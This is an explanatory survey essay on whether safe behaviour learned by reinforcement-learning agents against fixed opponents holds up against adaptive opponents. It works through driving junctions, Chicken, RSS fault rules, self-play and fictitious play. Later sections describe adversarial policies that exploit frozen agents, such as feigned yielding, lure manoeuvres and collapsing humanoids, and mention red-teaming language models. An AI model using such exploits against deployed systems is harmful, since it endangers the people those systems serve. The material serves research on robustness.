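# Whether safe behavior learned against fixed opponents survives opponents that learn to exploit it

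## Safe behavior, constraints and opponents

Machine-learning systems often act alongside people and other programs, for example on roads, in games and in conversations. Developers usually want such a system to respect a safety constraint while it does its job, such as avoiding collisions or refusing harmful instructions. They train and test that behavior against a particular set of other participants. Those participants can change afterwards, and some may change because they have watched the system and worked out what makes it fail. Whether the safe behavior then lasts is a question for several fields, including reinforcement learning, game theory and the study of adversarial attacks.

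When two vehicles approach a junction, one can be treated as the agent, the system whose safety is in question. The other is then the opponent, which here means any other decision-maker whose actions affect what happens to the agent. An opponent need not be hostile, so a courteous driver is also an opponent.

### Policies, games and self-play

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each observation. At the junction, the observation might be the positions and speeds of both cars, and the actions might be to accelerate, hold speed or brake. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agent observes the state, applies an action, and then observes the next state and a number called the reward. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the agent's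 goal as a policy that maximizes the sum of expected rewards. If the car earns reward for clearing the junction quickly, then after many simulated approaches it might learn a simple policy of going whenever the other car slows.

The other driver also has a policy. Here $\pi$ denotes the agent's policy and $\mu$ the opponent's. A Markov game models several agents acting step by step in a shared, changing state. In the two-player version in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024), both players choose an action at each step, and the pair of actions determines the reward and the probabilities of the next state. The agent's performance therefore depends on $\pi$ and $\mu$ together.

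A fixed opponent does not change its strategy in response to the agent, though it can still react from moment to moment. For example, a car that brakes whenever another comes close is fixed as long as its braking rule stays the same whatever policy the agent adopts. With a fixed opponent, the game becomes an ordinary single-agent problem, because the opponent's behavior can be treated as part of the environment.

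An adaptive opponent chooses or learns its strategy after observing or querying the agent. Nguyen-Tang and Arora model a very well-informed one, whose reply can depend on every policy the learner has used so far, including the current one. They prove that for any learner there is a game and an adaptive opponent against which the learner's average shortfall never shrinks. The shortfall is measured against the best single policy the learner could have held throughout, counting how the opponent would have replied to that policy. The proof relies on an opponent that never forgets the learner's first policy. Efficient learning is possible if the opponent has a short memory, follows a fixed rule for replying and responds similarly to similar policies. These results concern reward rather than safety, and a driver looking for a weakness may not respond so consistently.

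Reducing the game to a single-agent problem also helps attackers. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) points out that developers commonly deploy a trained policy with its weights frozen. An attacker then faces a stationary target and can train against it with standard reinforcement learning, just as an agent does when it learns against fixed opponents.

During training, developers can script the second driver, replay recordings of people, or use self-play, in which the agent practices against copies of itself. The driving-simulation paper *TerraZero* (2026) adds the agent's own earlier checkpoints as opponents. In self-play the traffic improves along with the agent, so practice gets harder without anyone designing harder scenarios. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy through self-play over 1.6 billion simulated kilometers.

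Self-play has produced something close to the junction example. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) built 63 scenarios in which two cars running the same self-play policy would collide if neither changed speed. One car was on a main road and the other was on a side road behind a stop line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the scenarios the car on the main road gave way, which is the reverse of the traffic rule. Hiding the stop lines from the cars changed which one yielded in only one scenario. The two copies were following a convention from self-play that a car running a different policy may not follow.

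### Putting a limit on collisions

A reward for speed alone makes for a reckless driver, so the developer adds a second score. Cost counts safety violations, here 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The budget $d$ is the expected cost that the constraint allows. The agent's problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi,\mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi,\mu) \le d,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected total reward and $J_C$ the expected total cost when the agent follows $\pi$ and the opponent follows $\mu$. If each episode is a single meeting at the junction, $J_C$ is just the probability of a collision. Without $\mu$ this is the constrained Markov decision process, the standard model in safe reinforcement learning.

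The right size for a fixed penalty per violation is hard to guess, even though fixing the penalty looks simpler. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. With a penalty of 1, the robot spent far too much time outside the safe region, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

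Lagrangian methods let training find the fine. They maximize

$$J_R(\pi,\mu) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi,\mu) - d\bigr)$$

and adjust the multiplier $\lambda$, the price of a violation, as they go. After each round $\lambda$ moves by an amount proportional to $J_C - d$, with a floor at zero, so the price climbs while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. The price tends to lag behind the behavior. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which the penalty is first too weak and then overshoots, so that violations alternate with excessive caution. There is a classical duality theorem behind the method, but it applies to a linear-programming form of the problem. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026), which uses a Lagrangian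 update to train several neural-network agents, reports measured violation rates and claims no such guarantee, since its own problem is non-convex and partially observed.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues introduced, restricts each update instead. It looks only at policies close to the current one and picks the most rewarding whose estimated cost stays within $d$. For the idealized update they prove that the next policy's cost is at most

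$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ caps the size of the step and $\gamma$, just under 1, discounts later costs. The term $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from taking the new policy's action once and then returning to the old policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the denominator is 0.0001, so the bound is loose. CPO looked better in practice than the bound suggests. Across the simulated robots, it drove the cost almost directly to the limit, while the Lagrangian method often over- or under-corrected on the way. When more risk brings more reward, we should expect an agent to use all the cost the limit allows, and it matters who that cost falls on.

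Other work studies safety constraints that involve several agents. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) give each agent in a cooperative team its own cost limit. Each agent's cost depends on everyone's actions, so one car's driving can push another car over its limit. They remark that safe multi-agent methods concentrate on enforcing safety during training and that hardly anyone has studied how to attack the trained agents. Their own attack tampers with what the agents observe, not with the other participants. In *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023) study two competing players under a shared constraint. Their solution is a constrained Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own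 policy while still meeting the constraint. This is reasonable when both players must obey the constraint, but it doesn't cover a player who is willing to break it or is trying to.

### What the budget leaves open

All the estimates in these methods come from meetings with the training opponents. If opponent $\mu_i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of training, the condition that training actually enforces is

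$$\sum_i p_i\,J_C(\pi,\mu_i) \le d.$$

This sum has no term for an opponent outside the mix. If a policy meets the budget and its actions change only in situations that no training opponent brings about, the sum stays the same, but the collision probability against an opponent who does bring them about could be anything from 0 to 1. CPO's bound has the same limitation because its proof holds the next-state probabilities fixed, and these depend on $\mu$ once there is a second driver.

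Opponents can exploit an agent in familiar situations as well as unfamiliar ones. For example, a driver who feigns yielding slows down exactly as a yielding driver does, then keeps going once the agent has committed to moving. The agent learned to go in this situation because the drivers who slowed down in training did yield.

How much danger there is depends on what the new opponent wants.

**An indifferent opponent** differs from the training opponents but takes no account of the agent's policy. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured this case on 10,000 held-out traffic scenarios. Their plain self-play policy collided in 1.0% of cases among copies of itself and in 2.7% when the other vehicles replayed recorded human trajectories. The agent was at fault in 2.1% of cases in the second test, which is the fairer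 figure because replayed vehicles do not react and can drive into the agent from behind. Sisask and colleagues' policy also did worse in outside benchmarks than among copies of itself, and they list overreliance on other vehicles' cooperation as one likely reason. Their benchmarks changed the maps and the task as well as the traffic, so the opponents account for only some of the failures.

**A self-interested opponent** pursues its own goal and takes the agent's policy into account. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, give the example of a car merging into a busy lane. An aggressive merge may provoke a driver to block, and hesitation may invite others to speed up and close the gap. They argue that a fixed range of possible traffic behavior cannot represent this, because the behavior changes with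 the merging car's policy. *Investigating differences in behavior and brain in human-human and human-autonomous vehicle interactions* (2022) cites studies suggesting that people may take advantage of autonomous cars they know to be risk-averse. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) notes that when cooperation is beneficial, an agent may learn during training to cooperate in a way that others can exploit.

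At the junction, the other drivers' self-interest is fairly harmless. If the agent waits for the other car to slow before going, a driver in a hurry does best by never slowing, and the agent only loses time. An agent that braked for anyone who edged forward would encourage drivers to pull into smaller and smaller gaps, which could end in a crash that nobody wanted.

**An adversary** is trained or chosen to make the agent fail, and for safety the relevant failure is a violation. Ganguly and colleagues note that the worst opponent for the agent's reward need not be the worst for its constraint. The junction shows why. A driver who wants to ruin the agent's reward can park across the road, and then nobody collides. A driver who wants a collision has to lure the agent out. Testing against opponents that merely try to win could therefore miss the dangerous ones. (Exploitability, a standard measure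 from game theory, concerns payoff against the worst opponent, so it can miss them too unless the payoff includes the cost.)

### The junction in numbers

Suppose the agent goes whenever the other car slows, and its budget is a collision probability of 0.05 per meeting, which is far too high for a real road but makes the arithmetic easy. The collision probability is 0 against a car that yields and 0.01 against a car that drives on, because the agent occasionally misjudges. It is 0.40 against a car that pretends to yield and then accelerates.

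A developer who trains with equal numbers of yielding cars and cars that drive on will measure

$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.005,$$

a tenth of the budget. The feint produces 0.40, eight times the budget, from the same agent with the same weights.

The natural response is to put the feint into training. Let it make up a share $q$ of the meetings, with the rest split equally as before. The average cost of the unchanged policy is

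$$0.005(1-q) + 0.40q,$$

which stays at or below 0.05 until $q$ reaches $0.045/0.395$, about 11.4%. At a share of 10% the average is 0.0445 and the agent passes. Nine in ten of its remaining collisions come from an attack that the developer knew about and included on purpose. The Lagrangian price gives no help here: with the agent under budget $\lambda$ sinks to zero, and nothing in the objective discourages it from pulling out in front of the feint.

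Raising the share of feints to 20% helps only partly. The unchanged policy's average collision probability is then 0.084, so training has to change the policy, but only enough to bring the average back to 0.05. If the other two collision probabilities stay the same, a policy can meet the constraint while still crashing in 23% of feints.

A stricter constraint could apply in each situation separately, so that safe meetings with cars that drive on no longer lower the average. If those cars never slow, the expected collision probability among cars that do slow is $0.8q/(1+q)$, which exceeds 0.05 once $q$ passes about 6.7%, instead of 11.4%. The constraint would still average over yielding and feigning cars, because they look identical when the agent has to decide.

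Requiring $J_C(\pi,\mu_i) \le d$ for every training opponent $\mu_i$ gives each opponent a separate budget and removes the averaging over opponents. The agent above would then fail the constraint at any share of feints, provided the developer sampled enough of them to measure the 0.40. This matters because the developer chooses how common feints are in training, but other drivers determine how common they are on the road, and a feint that works is likely to become more common. Separate budgets still cover only the opponents the developer included in training.

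## Exploitability and worst-case safety

The obvious way to cover opponents missing from training is to require the agent to stay within its budget against the worst opponent it could meet. Game theorists have long evaluated policies against their worst opponent, but they usually measure payoff rather than violations.

### Best response, game value and exploitability

A best response is the strategy that does best for its user against one given policy. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the opponent's best response to the agent's policy $\pi$ is whichever $\mu$ makes the agent's expected payoff $J_R(\pi,\mu)$ smallest. The game value is the most that the agent can secure against such an opponent:

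$$v^* = \max_{\pi}\min_{\mu} J_R(\pi,\mu).$$

Exploitability is how far a policy's payoff against its worst opponent falls below that value:

$$e(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\mu} J_R(\pi,\mu).$$

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth two points instead of one if either player chose scissors. The optimal policy plays rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. Every reply to it averages zero, which is the game value. A player who chooses each move a third of the time loses, on average, a third of a point per round to an opponent who always plays rock, so the exploitability of that policy is 1/3.

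Suppose an agent trains against an opponent that always plays rock. It learns to play paper every time and wins every round of training. Its exploitability is 2, the highest possible in this game, because an opponent who switches to scissors takes two points a round. *StratFormer* (2026) notes more generally that a best response to a fixed strategy can be highly exploitable if the model of the opponent is wrong.

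According to the minimax theorem, it makes no difference in a finite two-player zero-sum game which player has to reveal its policy first:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu} J_R(\pi,\mu) = \min_{\mu}\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi,\mu).$$

Players may randomize, and they reveal only the probabilities, not the draws. An agent with an optimal policy therefore averages at least $v^*$ against any opponent, including one that has studied it for years and adapted to it. Brown and colleagues mention an argument for assuming that the opponent knows the policy, since an adversary would eventually work it out in repeated play.

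The guarantee covers average payoff in two-player games with strictly opposed interests. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) points out that in other games, a player who follows a Nash equilibrium can end up with an arbitrarily low payoff if the other players don't follow the same equilibrium.

Exploitability is also a crude measure of skill. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is maximally exploitable, as is a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to exploit the agent, and they train opponents to estimate exploitability in games too large for an exact calculation. Davis (2015) similarly objects that exploitability ignores how likely the worst case is. For safety, this objection is weaker when opponents adapt, because an attack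 that is rare at first may become common.

### Worst-case cost

To measure safety in the same way, we can replace payoff with violations. The worst-case cost of a policy is

$$C(\pi,\mathcal{M}) = \max_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}} J_C(\pi,\mu),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of permitted opponents, and the agent meets its constraint if $C(\pi,\mathcal{M}) \le d$. The shares of different opponents in training have dropped out, so the agent at the junction has a worst-case cost of at least 0.40 as soon as $\mathcal{M}$ includes the driver who feigns yielding.

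Neither low exploitability nor low worst-case cost implies the other. Suppose whatever one car at the junction gains, the other loses. When the other car slows, the agent can go or wait. The other car can yield or only pretend to. The agent's payoff is its progress minus a penalty of 1 per collision, so going when the other car is pretending earns 1 point for progress minus 0.40 for expected collisions, or 0.60.

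| Agent's policy | Payoff if the other car yields | Payoff if it feigns | Exploitability | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Wait | 0 | −1 | 1.6 | 0 |

Going gives the agent a higher payoff than waiting, whatever the other car does. No opponent can push the agent's payoff below the game value of 0.6, but the agent crashes in 40% of feints. If it waits instead, it never crashes, but an opponent who relies on its caution can take the junction every time. Robots can fail this way too. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one of the robot defenders had no safety violations in ten trials against a human attacker, but it never held the line.

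The result depends on the penalty for a collision. With a penalty of $p$, going against a feint has an expected payoff of $1 - 0.4p$, which falls below the payoff of −1 for waiting once $p$ exceeds 5. At a penalty of 10, the game value is −1, going has an exploitability of 2, and waiting has an exploitability of 0. The waiting agent still loses the junction every time, and its exploitability is zero only because no other policy can guarantee a higher payoff. Low exploitability could therefore be evidence of safety if the penalty were high enough, but the developer would have to know the right penalty, which, as we have seen, is hard to guess.

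Game theorists use the word "safe" differently. In the literature on safe opponent exploitation, such as *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015), a safe strategy secures at least the game value in expectation, and an $\epsilon$-safe strategy has an exploitability of at most $\epsilon$. The aim is to profit from a weak opponent's mistakes without losing the guarantee against a strong one. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) extends the idea to large poker games, where players have only an approximate equilibrium strategy, by replacing the game value with that strategy's worst-case payoff.

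By this definition, with a collision penalty of 1, going is a safe strategy and waiting is not. Another difference appears in repeated games. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes Ganzfried and Sandholm's strategies as using an explicit safety allowance that depends partly on the match history. This makes sense for poker, where a player can risk earlier winnings and still finish with at least the game value. In driving, time saved at a hundred junctions does not make a collision at the next one acceptable.

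### Which opponents to permit

Both drivers lose in a crash, so traffic isn't a zero-sum game. Ganzfried's example is Chicken, in which two drivers head for a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. The agent's payoff comes first in each pair below.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Agent goes straight | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Let $s$ be the probability that the agent goes straight. A self-interested opponent that knows $s$ expects a payoff of $(1-s) - 10s$ from going straight and $-s$ from swerving. It therefore goes straight only if $s$ is below 0.1, whereas an adversary that wants a collision always goes straight.

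| How often the agent goes straight | Self-interested opponent's best response | Collision probability with that opponent | Worst-case cost over all opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Go straight | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | Go straight | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 20% | Swerve | 0 | 0.20 |
| Always | Swerve | 0 | 1 |

If $\mathcal{M}$ contains only self-interested opponents, the most reckless agent in the table never crashes, while an agent that goes straight 5% of the time sometimes does. The reckless agent relies on the other driver backing down to avoid a crash. An opponent that would rather take −10 than back down for −1 will crash into it at every meeting. An opponent willing to sacrifice its own payoff is therefore more dangerous than a rational competitor, because the threat of a crash does not deter it.

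Sometimes an opponent can hurt the agent without lowering its own payoff. Chicken has an equilibrium in which each driver swerves 90% of the time and they collide in 1% of meetings. The opponent averages −0.1 against this strategy whether it swerves or goes straight. If it always goes straight, the collision probability rises to 10% and the agent's average payoff falls from −0.1 to −1.9.

Ganzfried adds that an opponent who looks irrational may simply value the outcomes differently, or may have settled on a different equilibrium. Ganzfried proposes a compromise called a safe equilibrium, which assumes that the opponent tries to minimize the agent's payoff with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise pursues its own interest. In Chicken, the equilibrium policy remains suitable until $\epsilon$ reaches 0.1, and above that the agent should always swerve. Ganzfried suggests larger values of $\epsilon$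 for settings such as driving, where lives are at stake. That seems sensible, but $\epsilon$ has the same weakness as the share of feints in training, because the developer picks it and opponents don't have to match it.

An opponent's physical limits matter as much as its motives. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) trained an adversary to drive a lead car so that the car behind would run into it. They tested two following cars, one trained by imitating driving examples and the other by reinforcement learning, and varied the speeds the lead car could use. They measured the average number of collisions per 2,500 five-minute episodes.

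| Lead car's speed range (m/s) | Imitation learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 17–30 | 486.6 | 0 |
| 12–30 | 799.6 | 0 |
| 17–35 | 315.2 | 1.2 |
| 12–35 | 644.0 | 2.0 |

The car trained by reinforcement learning had no collisions until the lead car could exceed 30 m/s, which was outside the range both followers had trained on. A developer who tested only up to 30 m/s would have reported no collisions.

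In the other column, the imitation learner's collisions fell from about 800 to 644 when the opponents' top speed rose from 30 to 35 m/s. The true worst case can't have improved, because the larger set of permitted opponents still includes all the old ones. But these figures come from adversaries that were still learning and may not have found the best attack available. Testing against a trained adversary gives only a lower bound on how bad the worst case is.

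### Preventable violations and fault

If the set of opponents is large enough, every agent will fail against some of them. For example, a driver determined to ram a car waiting at a red light will probably succeed. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car on a busy highway, surrounded by other vehicles. The car cannot ensure that none of them hits it, and if it had to avoid such situations, it could never leave the parking lot.

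A raw violation count can make a faultless agent look dangerous, because it includes collisions that were the adversary's fault. Kuutti and colleagues criticize an earlier adversary on these grounds. It learned to approach the tested car from behind at high speed, which made the collision extremely hard to avoid and would have put the adversary at fault on a real road. They placed their own adversary in front of the tested car partly for this reason.

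One remedy is to count only preventable violations, those the agent could have avoided by acting differently, given what the opponent did. Averaged over many meetings, a natural version of the worst case is

$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}}\Bigl[J_C(\pi,\mu) - \min_{\pi'} J_C(\pi',\mu)\Bigr].$$

The second term is the cost that remains even for a policy $\pi'$ chosen with full knowledge of that opponent. Against the driver who rams stationary cars, both terms are close to 1, so their difference is near zero. Against the feint, a policy of waiting reduces the second term to 0, so the difference is the full 0.40.

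This has two problems. If $\pi'$ can be a policy of never driving, nearly every crash is preventable, so $\pi'$ should have to drive a reasonable amount. $\pi'$ is also chosen with hindsight, which the agent lacks when it meets a feint. A preventable crash therefore shows only that some other policy would have done better against that driver, not that the agent was careless.

Fault is a separate matter because it depends on whether somebody broke a rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye developed a formal rule of this kind, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They start from the duty of care in tort law, under which drivers must take reasonable care but may make reasonable assumptions about how badly others will behave.

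Take one car following another in the same lane, with speeds $v_r$ for the rear car and $v_f$ for the front car. RSS assumes that the front car brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$. The rear car needs a response time $\rho$, during which it might still be accelerating at up to $a$, and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The safe distance is

$$D = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

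or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are how far the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is how far the front car travels.

When the gap drops below $D$, the situation is dangerous, and the rear car must respond properly by braking at $b_{\min}$ or harder after the response time. A car that fails to respond properly is responsible for a resulting collision. We can prove by induction that a car following the rule never hits the one in front. Each dangerous period starts from a gap that was just large enough, so a proper response either restores a safe gap or stops the car without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next period. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof for this lengthwise part of the model.

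Similar rules cover sideways movement, junctions and pedestrians. For example, a green light doesn't entitle a car to hit another car that is stuck in the intersection. RSS also includes a limited duty to prevent accidents that others are causing. If another car fails to respond properly, the agent must avoid the crash when it can do so without endangering anyone else, or it shares the responsibility.

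Setting the parameters of RSS amounts to choosing $\mathcal{M}$. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 2$, $b_{\min} = 4$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s². Then $D$ is about 40.4 m, and no front car that brakes within the 8 m/s² limit can make the agent hit it. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead, the agent needs 45.4 m, so it may crash even though it follows the rule.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) objects, roughly, that real conditions are so varied and uncertain that it is hard to ensure safety and still leave the car enough freedom to drive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the rear car can't know how hard the front car can brake, and that their proof fails if the assumed limit is wrong. They reply that some limit is unavoidable, because with $b_{\max}$ set to infinity, the agent would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing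 still, which in the example means a gap of 65.4 m. They want regulators to settle on reasonable values. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) agrees that a single road user can't ensure absolute safety by its own behavior.

This is a good reply for ordinary traffic, where hardly anyone brakes to cause a crash. It is weaker against an adversary, who can look up the regulator's limit and brake harder. The adversary would be responsible, but the collision would still happen. In the feint at the junction, if the agent pulls out while the other car still has room to stop and that car accelerates instead, the other driver is likewise responsible under RSS. The duty to escape may not help much, since the escape only has to work if the other car keeps its current acceleration, which a hostile driver can change. The agent could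 have a collision probability of 0.40 and never be at fault. A developer who filters out collisions that were someone else's fault would discard the evidence that the agent is exploitable.

An opponent can even cause a crash without clearly being at fault. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car that follows another at a safe distance until the one in front swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle. The follower couldn't see the stationary vehicle and may be unable to stop. The follower isn't responsible, because RSS allows it to assume that the car ahead is keeping its own safe distance. The car that swerved failed to keep its safe distance but wasn't in the collision, and they are unsure whether it can be blamed. An adversary rewarded for the agent's collisions would have a strong incentive to learn this maneuver.

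## Self-play as a source of robustness

Developers can't list every trick a hostile opponent might invent, so it would help if training found the tricks by itself. Self-play looks like a way to get this. In a zero-sum game, every weakness in one copy of the agent is a chance for the other copy to score. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe this hope before putting it to the test. The argument goes roughly like this:

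1. Self-play supplies an opponent that always looks for the agent's weaknesses.
2. An idealized version of self-play converges to an equilibrium.
3. In a two-player zero-sum game, nobody can exploit an equilibrium policy.

If all this holds in practice, a policy trained with enough self-play should be very hard to exploit. Training against opponents that learn does seem to help. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that language models became more robust when their attackers learned alongside them than when the attackers were frozen.

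The claim about equilibrium policies restates the minimax theorem, which holds only when the players' interests are strictly opposed. In Overcooked, a cooperative video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, one self-play policy scored 240 with a copy of itself. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes training a partner to lower that score without plain sabotage, and the score fell to 4.6. In zero-sum games, it is unclear whether self-play gets close to an equilibrium in practice.

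### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951, is the classic idealization of self-play. In each round, both players choose a best response to the average of the other's past play. Robinson proved in the same year that these averages converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

Suppose two players start with rock in rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. Each then plays the best response to the mix of moves the other has made so far, switching moves when two are tied. Their first nine moves are rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock, so each has played rock four times, paper twice and scissors three times. An opponent can gain at most 1/9 of a point per round on average against a player who mixes moves in those proportions, but a full point per round against one who always plays the latest move, rock.

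So the guarantee applies to the average policy, and the latest policy can be just as exploitable as earlier ones. To get the guarantee, a developer has to deploy the average, for example by keeping all the old policies and drawing one at random before each game. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, trained two neural networks instead. One learns an approximate best response to the other players' past behavior. The other learns to imitate the agent's own past best responses, so it behaves like the average policy. In Leduc Hold'em, a miniature poker game with six cards, their method approached an equilibrium while common reinforcement learning methods diverged.

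Even the average may converge very slowly. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that after $t$ rounds the players' combined exploitability shrinks like $t^{-1/2}$, so that halving it takes four times as many rounds. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved this with a game of ten moves per player in which ties play no part. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, built a game for every whole number $k \geq 2$, with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ moves per player, in which exploitability shrinks only like $t^{-1/k}$. With 76 moves per player, $k$ is 8, and halving the exploitability takes $2^8 = 256$ times as many rounds.

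These games were specially constructed, and most games are probably easier. But in deep reinforcement learning, even one round takes a lot of computation, because finding a best response means solving a whole reinforcement learning problem. Training therefore has to stop early, at an approximate best response. One version of fictitious play allows such approximations, but the errors must still shrink towards zero, and nobody can check that they do in a game the size of Go.

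### Cycles

Ordinary self-play drops the average and trains each new version against the latest one. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that this assumes transitivity, meaning that a version which beats its predecessor also beats everything its predecessor could beat. That is true if each policy $v$ has a rating $f(v)$ and the result of a match depends only on the difference,

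$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w).$$

In a transitive game, where the players' ratings determine who wins, it hardly matters whom the agent trains against, since anything that raises its rating helps against everyone. Rock-paper-scissors is cyclic and has no such rating. If the agent starts with rock, the next version plays paper, the one after that plays scissors, and then rock returns. Each version always beats the one before it, but the agent never gets better. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game in a broad class is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and they remark that few games are purely one or the other.

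Learning rules that shift players gradually towards the actions that have worked best so far don't necessarily fix this. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) shows that when the equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their actions, a quantity that acts like a distance from the equilibrium stays constant. The players therefore circle the equilibrium forever, and almost every path comes back arbitrarily close to where it started. The players' average play still converges, as in fictitious play. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) extends the cycling result to a large class of more complicated games.

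Something similar could happen at the junction. If the agent trusts cars that slow down, the other copies learn to slow down and pretend to yield, and the agent learns to wait. Once the agent waits for every car, the copies gain nothing by pretending rather than driving on, so they stop, and the agent benefits from trusting again. The finished agent's exploitability would depend on where in this cycle the developer happened to stop training.

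There is an argument that strong players needn't worry about cycles. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, suggest that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the amount of cycling among policies of similar skill. The top is wide in the middle and narrow at the tip, so near the equilibrium the stronger player nearly always wins.

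Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle can be very wide, since Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ policies, each of which beats the next. In their proof, each player can send the other at least 1,000 bits through its choice of moves before either has made a win or a loss impossible. That is enough for each of $2^{1000}$ policies to identify itself, after which the two players can produce whatever result the cycle requires, with one of them losing on purpose. Nobody would play like this, and Czarnecki and colleagues expect such policies to be weak. Their claim about the tip is based on experiments with nine games, not on this proof.

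### What the copies never try

Self-play can also converge and still leave a weakness, because the players learn by making small changes to what they already do. A feint requires the driver to make two coordinated changes, slowing down convincingly and then accelerating at the right moment. The driver loses time if it only slows down, and it doesn't deceive the opponent if it only accelerates. If neither change helps by itself, both copies may stay in a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either of them although a larger one would.

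The agent then gets no practice against feints, because its opponent never makes any. An equilibrium policy has to respond well to every possible deviation, including ones that never come up in equilibrium play. A neural network only learns from the situations that training produces, and in self-play both players have the same habits and probably the same blind spots. Wang and colleagues note that self-play tends to find the easily discovered exploits and train the agent to resist them, so the ones that remain could be quite hard to find. An adversary that starts from scratch and trains only against the finished agent has a better chance of finding them, since it need not share the agent's habits.

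### Robots that fall over untouched

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave and colleagues tried this on simulated robots playing two-player zero-sum games. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The other games were a soccer penalty shootout and sumo wrestling, played by either humanoid or four-legged robots. Other researchers had previously trained the agents under attack through self-play against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion timesteps.

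The attackers froze each agent and trained an adversary against it. The adversary could observe the agent's actions but had no access to its network. Its only reward came at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. It trained for 20 million timesteps, 1.5% to 2.9% as many as the agents had, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of games, while the ordinary blocker trained by self-play won 47%. The adversary never stood up but collapsed into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner fell over with nothing in its way. In humanoid sumo, a player who falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three wrestlers fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary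 opponents won.

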